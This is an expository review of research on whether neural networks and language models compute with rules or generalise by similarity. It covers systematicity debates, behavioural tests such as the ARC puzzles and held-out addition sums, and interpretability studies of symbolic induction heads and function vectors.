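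Fodor and Pylyshyn could still answer that such a network merely implements a symbol system. Smolensky responded that networks come close to symbol systems without matching them exactly. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) calls this position limitivism and presents evidence for it from GPT-OSS, a downloadable OpenAI model. McCoy and colleagues edited the model's activations to change which filler was in which role, for example by moving "clever" from the object of a sentence to the subject. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model's answer changed as predicted 90.3% of the time on average. They take the failures as evidence that the model's symbols are only approximate. But the edits relied on estimates of the model's codes, and errors in those estimates may have caused some of the failures.

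In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) use Marr's levels of analysis to treat symbol systems as descriptions of the problems minds solve, and networks as accounts of the steps by which minds approximately solve them. On this view, networks add to the symbolic description, for example by explaining the errors people make.

The objection that a network merely implements a symbolic system is also weak when the question is how the network itself works. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain human thought and considered the hardware a side issue. Finding that a language model implements operations over variables would be a discovery about its mechanism.

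### A network trained to combine words

Lake and Baroni wanted to show that practice can make an ordinary network systematic. They used the same kind of task for their network as for the 25 people. Some words in the invented language stand for colours, and others are functions:

| Instruction | Output | What the function does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| dax fep | red red red | Repeats the colour before it three times |
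| wif blicket dax | green red green | Puts the second colour between two copies of the first |
| dax kiki lug | blue red | Reverses the order of its two arguments |
| wif blicket dax kiki lug | blue green red green | Applies "blicket", then "kiki" |

Lake and Baroni wrote the language's functions as rules with variables. The rule for "kiki" is x₁ kiki x₂ → [x₂][x₁], where each x can be any string of words and the brackets mean "interpret this part". The people and the network saw 14 examples but not the rules, and had to interpret 10 new instructions.

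The network was a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights. It trained on 100,000 puzzles, each with its own randomly generated rules, so it could not rely on one fixed meaning for "kiki" and had to infer each word's meaning from the examples in its input. Lake and Baroni also included typical human errors among the training answers, at about the rate people made them.

They trained the network ten times and analysed the most systematic version. Answers sampled according to its probabilities were right 82.4% of the time, and it made no errors when they took its most probable answer each time. On outputs longer than any in the examples, the sampled answers were right 77.8% of the time, compared with 72.5% for people.

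In an existing test called SCAN, networks translate commands such as "walk twice" into actions. In one version, "jump" appears only by itself during training but appears in longer commands in the test. A transformer with ordinary training got 99.27% of the test commands wrong, while one with Lake and Baroni's training got 0.22% wrong. But their training did not help on commands that required longer outputs than any in training, where the error rate was 100%. It also failed completely on three kinds of new sentence structure in another test. Lake and Baroni conclude that their method works when a new puzzle resembles the practice puzzles, even if the instructions are new.

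Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) found in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that 179 of the 200 validation puzzles used a combination of functions that also occurred in training, if word names and colours are ignored. On its worst puzzle, the network answered only 41% of the instructions correctly and treated a word for "twice" as if it meant "thrice".

The network still had to work out from the examples which word had which function, so the overlap doesn't mean it had memorised the answers. Applying a familiar operation when new words fill its variables is a large part of following a rule. But because of the overlap, most of these puzzles didn't test whether the network could learn a new combination of operations. The network's confusion of "twice" with "thrice" is a more serious problem, although the only example of "twice" in that puzzle also contained "thrice".

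### Systematic behaviour and systematic representations

Lake and Baroni tested their network's behaviour, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about the structure of mental representations. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, complain that researchers often confuse the two. A system behaves systematically if it handles new combinations of familiar parts. It has systematic representations if its internal states are built from reusable parts and its processing depends on how those parts are arranged.

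Tests of systematic behaviour sometimes have an easier solution than the one the experimenter intended. In an example Vegner and colleagues give from animal research, psychologists showed animals a pair of matching shapes and had them choose between another matching pair and a mismatched one. Some animals that seemed to grasp "same" and "different" were responding to how varied the items in a display were. Bastings and colleagues argued in 2018 that SCAN has a similar weakness, because networks can do well on it with simple tricks.

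Passing even a test without shortcuts would not by itself show that a model has systematic representations. That inference assumes that nothing else could produce systematic behaviour, which is a stronger form of Fodor and Pylyshyn's second premise and part of what the two sides dispute. Vegner and colleagues accept that a model would overcome the challenge if it behaved systematically without systematic representations. Identifying such a model would require looking inside it.

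Being able to read variables from a network's activations doesn't show that the network can handle new combinations of them. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer in 2024 on a task with several hidden variables. The variables could be read from its activations, but it still failed on new combinations. McCoy and colleagues suggest one way this could happen, using the arithmetic that links the vectors for "man", "woman", "king" and "queen". If "queen" had never appeared in the training data, training would not have moved its vector into the right place, however orderly the other vectors were.

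A network may also fail because of how the test is designed. In COGS, one test of systematicity, networks translate sentences into logical formulas. When researchers removed irrelevant symbols from the formulas and made other changes that kept their meaning, the same kinds of network did much better on new sentence structures.

### Hard cases for the definition

A system can compute with a rule that has exceptions. For example, a speaker might first look for a stored past tense, such as "went", and add "-ed" only if there isn't one. Adding "-ed" is still a rule here, because the speaker treats all the remaining verbs alike, including new ones. Rumelhart wanted a single process that would produce both the regular forms and the exceptions. Such a process could give the same past tenses without any step that adds "-ed" to whatever stem it receives. It would then conform to the rule without computing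 with it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's own example has exceptions too. "John went to the store and Mary went to the store" implies that John went to the store, but "The flag is red, white and blue" doesn't imply that the flag is blue. They concluded that either people don't think in English or the rules of thought apply to something subtler than word order. Like appeals to competence, this defence can be tested only if someone describes the hidden structure before seeing which cases fail.

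A system can compute with a rule but apply it unreliably, for example by repeating the first word but losing its place one time in ten. If each application of a rule succeeds 90% of the time and errors are independent, an instruction that needs three applications should succeed about 73% of the time (0.9³). Accuracy should therefore fall gradually as instructions get longer. It can also vary with the words, since a system may misread rare ones. But if a system is nearly perfect on one set of words and fails on another that it reads equally well, unreliability is a poor explanation for the failure.

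In 1994 Hadley distinguished levels of systematicity. A weakly systematic learner can handle new sentences if each word has already appeared in the same role. A strongly systematic learner can also use a word in a role where it has never appeared. Kim and Linzen found in 2020 that networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. By the definition used here, those networks had at best learned a rule for the nouns they had already seen as objects, rather than for all nouns.

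Every working rule has limits. An adder that overflows above eight digits is still an adder, and we can state its limit without listing the sums tried when it was built. If we can only say where an operation works by listing the fillers that appeared in training, calling it a rule explains nothing about new cases.

This criterion is hard to apply to large language models because outsiders rarely know which words appeared in which roles in a model's training data. Vegner and colleagues conclude that researchers may have to limit claims of strong systematicity to networks they train themselves.

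## Behavioural tests that separate similarity from rules

Researchers who train a network themselves can keep certain combinations out of its training data and then test the network on them. They can't do this with a finished language model, so they change a familiar task or ask the model to state the rule behind its answer.

### A missing combination

Psychologists have long used invented categories to find out whether people classify things by rules or by similarity. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, turned the idea into a test for networks. In their illustration, any green object is a "dax" and any purple object is a "fep", whatever its shape. The learner studies a few objects and must then name a green circle, which it has never seen. The training examples come in three versions:

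| Version | Training examples | Answer by rule | Chance of "dax" by similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cue conflict | Green diamond: dax. Purple circle: fep | Dax by colour, fep by shape | 50% |
| Zero shot | Green diamond: dax. Purple diamond: fep | Dax | 88% |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond: dax. Purple diamond and purple circle: fep | Dax | 47% |

The last column uses the exemplar formula, where distance is the number of features that differ and c is 2. With partial exposure, the green diamond and the purple circle each differ from the green circle in one feature, so each has a similarity of e⁻² = 0.135. The purple diamond differs in both, so its similarity is e⁻⁴ = 0.018. The share for "dax" is 0.135 / (0.135 + 0.135 + 0.018), or 47%.

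The purple circle is the only difference between the last two versions. It fits the colour rule, so seeing it doesn't affect a learner that uses the rule, but it makes a learner that goes by similarity less accurate. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore measure reliance on similarity as accuracy with zero shot minus accuracy with partial exposure. Here this difference is 41 percentage points for the similarity learner and 0 for the rule learner. The cue conflict version tests whether the learner picks up one feature more easily than the other.

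The networks tested mostly behaved like the similarity learner. One small network labelled film reviews as positive or negative, with the presence of the word "film" used in place of shape. On reviews with the missing combination, it was right 84% of the time with zero shot and 30% with partial exposure. Another network labelled faces as male or not, and its training data contained no blond men. It labelled 75% of blond men correctly if its training data included no other blond people either, but 60% if its training data included some.

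Partial exposure also creates a correlation between colour and shape (0.58), and a network might just be responding to that. Dasgupta and colleagues tried other mixtures of examples with the same correlation and found much better performance. But every such mixture includes some examples of the combination that partial exposure leaves out, so the improvement is unsurprising and doesn't rule out the correlation as the explanation.

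A more complicated rule could also explain the failures. "Only green diamonds are daxes" fits all three examples in the partial exposure version, and it makes the green circle a fep. The review network scored 30%, below the 50% expected of an undecided learner. That score fits a rule of this kind, but it also fits the network's strong preference for the word "film" in the cue conflict version. Dasgupta and colleagues use "rule" to mean a decision based on as few features as possible. A heuristic can also fit that definition, so the test separates learners that use few features from learners that use many, which is only part of the difference between rules and similarity.

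### The same test in weights and in prompts

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, ran the partial exposure test on small transformers trained on artificial data. They put the examples either in the training data or in the prompt. When the networks had learned the examples in training, and so stored them in their weights, they always followed the rule. When the examples were in the prompt, the networks split their answers evenly between the two labels that similarity favours. The prompts also contained a third label, so the even split was not random guessing.

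Chan and colleagues then tested a language model with 70 billion weights, using words for colours and shapes, with nonsense words as labels. The model tended to answer by colour even when the examples gave no reason to, so they compared its answers with those it gave in a cue conflict version of the test. Its answers shifted towards whichever feature the rule used, which means it was at least partly following the rule. A model with one billion weights showed almost no shift.

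Small transformers also began to follow rules in their prompts after the researchers trained them on sequences that required it. How a transformer uses its prompt therefore depends on its training as well as its architecture. Chan and colleagues suggest that ordinary language provides similar training because it is full of rule-like structure. Their experiment shows that such training would be enough to produce rule-following, but not that it caused the change in the large model.

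Their small transformers followed the rule when the examples were in the weights, whereas the review and face networks did not follow it. The networks and the data differed in too many ways to identify the cause of this difference, but the results conflict with any general claim that neural networks generalise by similarity.

### A hole in the addition table

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, left a whole region of cases out of training. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they trained it on a random 70% of the sums, it got all the others right. They then trained the model on every sum except those in which both numbers were from 40 to 60, a block of 441 out of 10,000. A model that had learned a rule for addition should do just as well inside the block, while one that relies on nearby sums should fail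 in the middle, where the closest training example is furthest away.

GPT-2 answered correctly near the edges of the block and failed in the middle. It succeeded when the sides of the block were only 10 long and did worse as the block grew. Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 also failed in places in the middle. The sums outside the block don't determine the answers inside it. They fit Kripke's "quus" as well as "plus", so a preference for ordinary addition has to come from the learner.

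A similarity system that averaged the nearest stored answers would get 50 + 50 about right, because stored sums that are too low would balance those that are too high. The hole is therefore evidence against this kind of averaging as well as against a general rule.

Hu and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to write out its additions column by column. Its errors then fell into triangles within the missing block. It could solve 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48, which requires adding 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column. Every sum that needs this step was in the missing block. GPT-2 had learned steps that it could reuse in new sums, but could not work out the missing step from 4 + 4 and 8 + 1.

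They count this as reasoning from cases, but the label is debatable. They accept that a rule-user may rely on a limited set of memorised steps, as people do with single-digit sums, if a reasonably sized training set can easily cover them. The full addition table does cover GPT-2's steps. The experiment shows that these steps were larger than a person would need, which is more precise than either label.

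Hu and colleagues put a program for column addition in the prompt and trained models to quote each line as they carried it out. After training on only 100 examples with numbers of up to five digits, GPT-3.5 scored over 95% on twelve-digit sums. The remaining errors were mostly slips, such as deleting two digits from a list instead of one, and they became more common in longer sums. A system that applies a rule unreliably should fail in this way. But the prompt contained the rule, so the result doesn't show that the models could have discovered it from examples.

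### Unfamiliar conventions

Outside researchers can't remove sums from a leading model's training data, but they can ask for sums in a notation that people rarely use. In base nine, each column carries at nine instead of ten, so 14 + 17 is 32. A model that recalls familiar sums should answer 31. In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues found that models did much worse on altered tasks of this kind than on the ordinary versions. Hu and colleagues report that this led some researchers to think models were reciting common answers.

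A system with a rule for ordinary addition that always carries at ten would also answer 31. A failure in base nine therefore shows that the base is not a variable in the model's procedure, but not that the model is recalling stored sums. Success can be just as ambiguous. GPT-2 learned base-nine addition perfectly from a random sample of sums, yet it had the same kind of gap when Hu and colleagues removed a block of sums from the training data.

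Models have improved a great deal since 2023, and the best ones now do well with scrambled alphabets, but a change of notation can still lower their accuracy. Evidence for this comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured cells before and after a change, and the solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. Language models usually receive the grids as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour.

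Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, replaced the ten digits with ten symbols, such as "!" and "&". A rule about colours and shapes should give the same answer after this renaming. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 twice on each set of puzzles:

| Puzzles | Digits | Symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 (the original ARC) | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
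| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder successor) | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

Beger and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.2 had been trained on ARC puzzles and had come to rely too heavily on the digits. Symbol grids may also be harder for the model to read, and asking it to copy them unchanged would test this. GPT-5.2 still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles written with symbols, so reliance on particular digits explains at most part of its success.

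### New numbers in old problems

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned school mathematics problems into templates so that the names and numbers could change while the method stayed the same. If a model relies on its memory of a worked problem, it should make more mistakes when the numbers change. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) cite the study as evidence that small variations made models unreliable. But a model that follows the right method could also do worse if the new numbers make the arithmetic harder.

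These results come from old models. In Quanta Magazine, Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses a later set of negative results from Apple as a training quirk and says that models since GPT-5.5 don't have the problem. He adds that it would be interesting to revisit the results, so his claim about newer models is an expectation rather than a new measurement.

*PotARCin* tested a 2026 model on fresh versions of the same problem, though with ARC puzzles instead of arithmetic. Its authors asked for five uses of each puzzle's rule:

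- write a program that carries it out
- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it
- invent a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

One test gave GPT-5.4 ten new sets of questions for each of 20 puzzles on which it had already answered all five questions correctly. The model passed 70% of the new sets but failed at least one set on 15 of the 20 puzzles.

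New details were probably not the main cause of the failures. When the researchers repeated the five tasks with the same random seed, GPT-5.4 still failed at least one of them in 25.5% of trials, compared with 30% for the new sets. The two procedures differed slightly, because for the new sets the researchers kept the model's original program instead of asking for another. GPT-5.4's answers seem to vary almost as much between attempts at the same puzzle as between versions of it, which suggests an unreliable procedure more than memory of particular grids.

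### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

ConceptARC is a set of simpler puzzles in the style of ARC, built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Beger, Mitchell and their colleagues gave its 480 test grids to three models from 2025. Each model had to produce the finished grid and describe the rule in words. The researchers classified each rule as the intended one, a different one that also fits the examples, or one that doesn't fit them.

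In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the digit that stands for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fits the examples, but the digits are arbitrary labels, and it gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead picked the second-smallest of the rarest digits and got the right colour.

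The table shows the results when the models received the grids as text and could run code. The last three columns cover correct answers only.

| Solver | Correct answers | Intended rule | Other rule that fits | Rule that doesn't fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
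| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% |

Excluding the 19% of people's rules that were missing or too unclear to judge, 91% were the intended rule. Compared with people, o3 was slightly more accurate but found the intended rule less often.

This comparison isn't quite fair to the models, because people saw coloured pictures and so could not have used the digits. When o3 received pictures too, it produced 29% of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 40%. Many of its errors came from misreading the grid, so accuracy understated how often it had recognised the rule.

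An unintended rule such as "sort the objects and remove the first two" is still a rule, because it applies to objects of any colour or shape. The study therefore gives good evidence that the models often used different concepts from people, but it doesn't show that they were matching stored examples. The written rules agreed with the models' own grids in over 90% of cases, which would also happen if a model worked out the grid first and then described what it had done. The rules were also unstable. When the researchers ran 48 test grids three times, the verdict on a model's rule was the same each time for only about 55% of the grids.

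### Using one rule in several ways

*PotARCin* goes further by checking whether a model can use the rule it seems to have found. On the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic produced 84% to 89% of the finished grids correctly. However, these three and the study's two Chinese models passed all five of the other tasks on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles the researchers made by hand, no model passed all five on more than 8%.

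Some of this drop is expected because passing every task is harder than passing one. A model that passes each of five independent tasks 90% of the time will pass all five only 59% of the time. The models did better than their separate scores would predict for independent tasks, by 7 to 19 percentage points on the public puzzles, so success on one task was correlated with success on the others.

When a model wrote a correct program for the rule but got another task wrong, its wrong answers agreed with the program only 21% of the time on the public puzzles. Beger and colleagues conclude that models often give answers that contradict a rule they have written correctly. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because a wrong answer must conflict with a program that is right about that case. But the 21% figure does show that a hidden flaw in the program can't explain most of the errors.

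Each task also started a new conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again from the examples. It may have found a different rule the second time and applied that one correctly. Giving the model its own program before asking the other questions would show whether it failed to find the rule again or failed to apply it.

### Recent scores on ARC-AGI

Scores on the ARC series have risen quickly. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes that performance on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% until 2024. OpenAI's o3 preview then scored 88% at its highest setting, and by 2026 the leading models had nearly saturated the test. The winner of the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the December 2026 results, and the best reached 91.25%.

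ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and up to 99.9% when the software also preserved its reasoning between requests. Faisal reports 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with a set-up that also preserved its reasoning.

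Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the higher score to the surrounding software. That software supplied memory, but the model still had to work out the games. A player who keeps forgetting earlier moves may fail despite understanding the rules well. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose low scores rose once it could keep its earlier reasoning.

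ARC Prize also observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. Stating the rules of a new game and then winning is much better evidence that a model uses rules than reciting a rule from a textbook, because the model can't have copied the new game's rules from a description of it. The model's moves may still have depended on something other than the rules it wrote down.

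### What ten correct answers are worth

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model applies a rule or relies on similarity. A model with the rule passes each item with a probability of 0.95, because it sometimes slips. A model that relies on similarity passes with a probability of 0.6. If the items are independent, the chances of ten passes out of ten are:

Rule: 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599

Similarity: 0.6¹⁰ = 0.00605

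A model that follows the rule is 99 times as likely to pass all ten tests as one that relies on similarity. A tester who began with even odds should favour the rule by about 99 to 1 after ten passes. With one failure among the ten, the odds would still be about 8 to 1 in favour of the rule.

The result depends on the items being independent. If they are so alike that any model that passes one will pass them all, ten passes count as one and the odds are only 0.95 / 0.6, or about 1.6 to 1. The result also depends on which two hypotheses are compared. A heuristic that works on all ten items would do as well as the rule, and only different items could distinguish the two.

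*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. If it had had the same independent chance on every grid, it would have solved all ten for only about 1% of the puzzles. It actually solved all ten for 23% of them, and none for 7%. Its overall score averages over puzzles it handled reliably and puzzles it hardly understood, so solving all ten grids for one rule is weak evidence that it can apply another.

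### When the test was in the training data

The figure of 0.6 for similarity assumes that the test items are unlike anything in the training data. If the model has trained on close variants, similarity might also work 95% of the time. Ten passes would then be equally likely under either explanation, and the odds would fall from 99:1 to even.

A tester usually doesn't know whether this has happened. Let q be the probability that close variants were in the training data. The chance of ten passes by similarity is then

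q × 0.599 + (1 − q) × 0.00605

| Probability of close variants (q) | Odds in favour of the rule after ten passes |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 99 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 9 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 to 1 |

Testing more items of the same kind barely helps, because a model that has trained on variants keeps passing as often as one with the rule. If q is 0.1, the odds can never exceed 10 to 1, however many items the model passes.

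This is a realistic worry for the ARC series. *PotARCin* cites reports that o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 trained on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and says other leading models probably did too. Keeping the test puzzles private prevents a model from memorising their answers, but developers can still produce many similar puzzles for training. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) warns that even carefully built fixed test sets become vulnerable as more training data targets them.

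Mondorf and colleagues tested eight language models, which averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC puzzles, public since 2023, and 31% on the new ones. The gap could come from training on the public puzzles or from the new puzzles being harder. For instance, the new counting puzzles show the count as stripes laid over the original grid, while the old ones usually showed it as a separate bar.

Practice on variants can teach a model the rule, so training on them doesn't prove that the model lacks it. Mondorf and colleagues trained a transformer with only 18 million weights on the new puzzles themselves. It solved all ten test grids for 2% of the puzzles with three examples of each puzzle, and for 58% with 24. The extra examples may have taught it the rules or given it closer cases to compare with. To find out which, an experimenter could use the same generator to withhold a whole region of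 each puzzle's possible grids, as Hu and colleagues did with sums.

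## Variables and roles inside language models

A model that computes with a rule should represent a variable, such as "the first word of the line", in a way that stays the same whichever word fills it. Researchers have looked for such representations in downloadable models. The induction head, a simpler component, copies text without using such a variable.

### Copying what came next

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. If the current token has occurred earlier in the prompt, the head attends to the token that followed it and makes that token a more likely prediction. Given "ticket cloud river ticket", it makes "cloud" more likely. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that adds information about the preceding token to each position's vector. The vector at "cloud" therefore contains information about "ticket", so the induction head's query at the second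 "ticket" matches the key at "cloud", and the head copies "cloud".

This works for words that never occurred together in the training data, so the head isn't looking up training text. It also passes the renaming test for rules, because renaming every word in the prompt renames the prediction in the same way. But it can only match a token with an identical token, so it can't match different words by role.

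The ABA puzzle shows this limit. In Yang and colleagues' prompts for Llama3-70B, the sign ^ follows each of the first two words of a line, so the prompt ends with the ^ after "cloud". Earlier ^ signs come before "river", "lamp", "carpet", "stone" and "cloud". An ordinary induction head could copy any of these five words, but not the correct answer, "ticket", which comes after a line break.

Induction heads may still explain some results that look like evidence of richer structure. In one experiment, language models learned from a prompt to trace a path through a hidden grid. The Dirichlet energy of their vectors, which Minegishi and colleagues used to measure alignment in analogies, reached its minimum shortly before accuracy rose. Other researchers have since proposed that induction heads could solve the task even if the models did not reorganise their vectors.

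### Three stages for one puzzle

Yang and colleagues propose that Llama3-70B solves the ABA puzzle with three kinds of attention head. For the lines "lamp river lamp", "stone carpet stone" and "ticket cloud", they would work as follows:

1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, replace words with variables. At the second "lamp", such a head attends to the first "lamp" because the words match. It copies the position of the first "lamp" within the line and leaves the word behind. The result serves as the variable A. In "lamp river river", the last word would match the second word instead, and the result would be B.
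2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, predict the next variable. From the end of the prompt, they attend to the last words of the two finished lines. Both carry the variable A, so the heads predict A.
3. *Retrieval heads*, in later layers, turn the variable back into a word. They attend to the word in the current line that carries A, which is "ticket", and copy it to the output.

The last stage works only if the model has already linked "ticket" to A and "cloud" to B. This linking is called variable binding. Yang and colleagues assume it without testing it here, relying on earlier work by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt, which suggests that language models bind two items by adding the same identifying vector to both.

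### The same word in different roles

To find these heads, the researchers needed prompts in which a variable changes but the words that matter stay the same. They paired prompts like these:

| | ABA prompt | ABB prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finished lines | lamp river lamp, stone carpet stone | river lamp lamp, carpet stone stone |
| Last line | ticket cloud | cloud ticket |
| Correct answer | ticket | ticket |

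Corresponding lines in the two prompts end in the same word, including the last line once it is completed. An experimenter can copy a head's activity from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If the head carries only the word, this should change nothing, but if it carries the variable, the copied activity carries B instead of A, and the model should move towards "cloud", the second word of the ABA prompt's last line.

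Yang and colleagues patched each head in this way, at the ends of the finished lines to find symbol abstraction heads and at the end of the prompt to find symbolic induction heads. For retrieval heads they kept the rule fixed and swapped only the two words of the last line. They scored each patch by how much it changed the model's preference between the two answers:

score = (cloud − ticket, after patching) − (cloud − ticket, before patching)

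Here each word stands for the raw number that the model converts into that word's probability. If "cloud" is 3 below "ticket" before the patch and 2 below it afterwards, the score is 1, although the model still answers "ticket". A positive score therefore shows that a head influences the answer, but not that the head alone can change it.

Only a small minority of the model's 5,120 heads had reliable scores, and these appeared in the expected order, from early to late layers. Their attention also largely followed the predicted paths. When the researchers disabled the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they disabled the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all the attention heads to get the same effect. This is good evidence that the model depends on all three groups, which a probe could not show.

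### Variables that keep traces of words

The codes for the variables depend partly on the word, so they are not purely abstract. Yang and colleagues compared the outputs of the first two kinds of head across many prompts. Outputs were most alike when the variable was the same, but they were also more alike when the word was the same.

Part of each output was still the same across words. A probe that learned to tell ABA from ABB on one set of words was over 98% accurate on entirely different words. Yang and colleagues leave open whether language models carry out symbolic processes exactly or only approximately. They suggest that the traces might help explain why the subject matter of a problem affects a model's reasoning, but they didn't test this.

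The probe may also be detecting a label for the whole rule instead of a variable attached to one word. There are only two rules, and a finished line ends in A whenever the rule is ABA and in B whenever it is ABB. Four-word patterns could distinguish these possibilities. AABA and ABBA are different rules that both end in A, so a code for the variable should be the same in both, while a code for the rule should differ. Yang and colleagues used four-word patterns for another purpose, but those patterns, AABA, ABCB and ABCC, all end in different variables.

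This ambiguity matters less for deciding whether a model uses rules or stored examples. A model that labels the prompt "ABA" and then copies the first word of the last line is also applying an operation that works for any word.

### Other models and other puzzles

The 2025 published version of the study covers 13 models from four families, with between 124 million and 72 billion weights. Given ten example lines, all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models solved the puzzles almost perfectly, and all had the three kinds of heads. The GPT-2 models did poorly and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads. Across models, success therefore correlates with having these heads, but the GPT-2 models are also older and smaller than all the others.

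The same three stages appeared when the models solved letter-string analogies and word analogies based on synonyms or opposites. The heads involved overlapped considerably with those for the ABA puzzle on the letter strings, but much less on the word analogies, where a head that mattered for one relation sometimes mattered less than average for another. A single mechanism that handled variables for every task would have produced more overlap, so the models seem to repeat a similar procedure with partly different components.

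### Function vectors

Symbolic induction heads have little in common with ordinary induction heads. Yang and colleagues scored every head in Llama3-70B both as a symbolic induction head and as an ordinary one, using a repeated list of random tokens for the ordinary score. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.11.

The correlation was 0.86 with a different measure, which identifies the heads that produce function vectors. In an earlier version of the study, Yang and colleagues reported 0.13 and 0.82 for the two comparisons. A function vector represents a task the model has picked up from examples in its prompt. Researchers make one by averaging the outputs of certain heads over many prompts that demonstrate the task. If they add it to the model's activations on a prompt with no examples, the model tends to perform the task. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), a study of how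 Gemma 2-2B learns from examples, credits the discovery to two groups, led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel.

Yang and colleagues take the high correlation to mean that the output of symbolic induction heads can be regarded as a function vector. On this view, the function vector, which had looked like a single code for a task, results from working out the next variable in a sequence. Correlation alone can't establish this, but later work tested the idea by intervening.

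### More examples, a stronger signal

Small models need more examples to solve the puzzle, so researchers can watch the circuit as examples are added. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. Gemma solved 17% of ABA puzzles with one finished line in the prompt and 99% with ten. The three kinds of head were already detectable after one line. In Gemma and Llama, mostly the same heads mattered at every stage, and the influence of individual heads in Gemma grew up to eightfold. The ranking of the most influential heads changed more often in Qwen.

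Wessel then saved activations from prompts with ten finished lines and patched them into prompts with one. Gemma's accuracy on ABA rose from 17% to 88%. Patching only the retrieval heads raised it to 67%, so part of the gain probably came from transferring the answer word itself. To control for this, Wessel used saved activations from prompts with the same rule but entirely different words. When only the symbolic induction heads were patched, Llama did as well with different words as with the same ones (83% for both on ABA). Different words gave 69% of the benefit in Gemma and 52% in Qwen. The signal is therefore almost independent of the words in Llama and only partly so in Gemma and Qwen, which is consistent with the traces that Yang and colleagues found.

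Another experiment removed the finished lines. A prompt that contains only "ticket cloud" doesn't determine an answer, and Gemma almost never repeated the first word. Patching 16 of its 208 heads with activations saved from ABA prompts made it do so in 56% of cases. With activations from ABB prompts, it repeated the second word in 73% of cases.

Function vectors worked even better. Wessel added Gemma's function vector for ABA, multiplied by 25, to the same kind of prompt, and the model repeated the first word 86% of the time. Disabling the retrieval heads lowered this to 13%. Disabling the symbolic induction heads lowered it only to 65%, and for ABB didn't lower it at all. This is what one would expect if the function vector supplies what the symbolic induction heads normally supply, and the retrieval heads then use it.

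Wessel concludes that examples strengthen a circuit that already exists in the weights rather than build a new procedure. The results fit this conclusion, but the task only requires the model to choose which of two words to copy. Wessel found the same growth in signal on letter-string analogies, which involve more than copying, but leaves open whether it extends to richer abstract reasoning.

### Networks that solve the puzzle without the three stages

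Small transformers that Li and Webb trained on ABA and ABB sequences developed symbol abstraction heads, but no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. The symbol abstraction heads, in the first layer, identified the rule from a finished line. The network then kept the two words of the unfinished line in separate parts of the vector at the last position. Later layers rotated this vector differently for the two rules, so that the correct word ended up in the part that determines the output.

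Attention was unnecessary too. Li and Webb trained a plain network that receives all the words at once and has no attention heads. After they overwrote its code for the role, it gave in every case the answer that fits the other rule, as the transformer did. They don't know how this network does the task. Their edit added the average difference between ABA and ABB activations to every layer at once, so it shows that the network has a code for the rule that works with any words, but not how the network uses that code.

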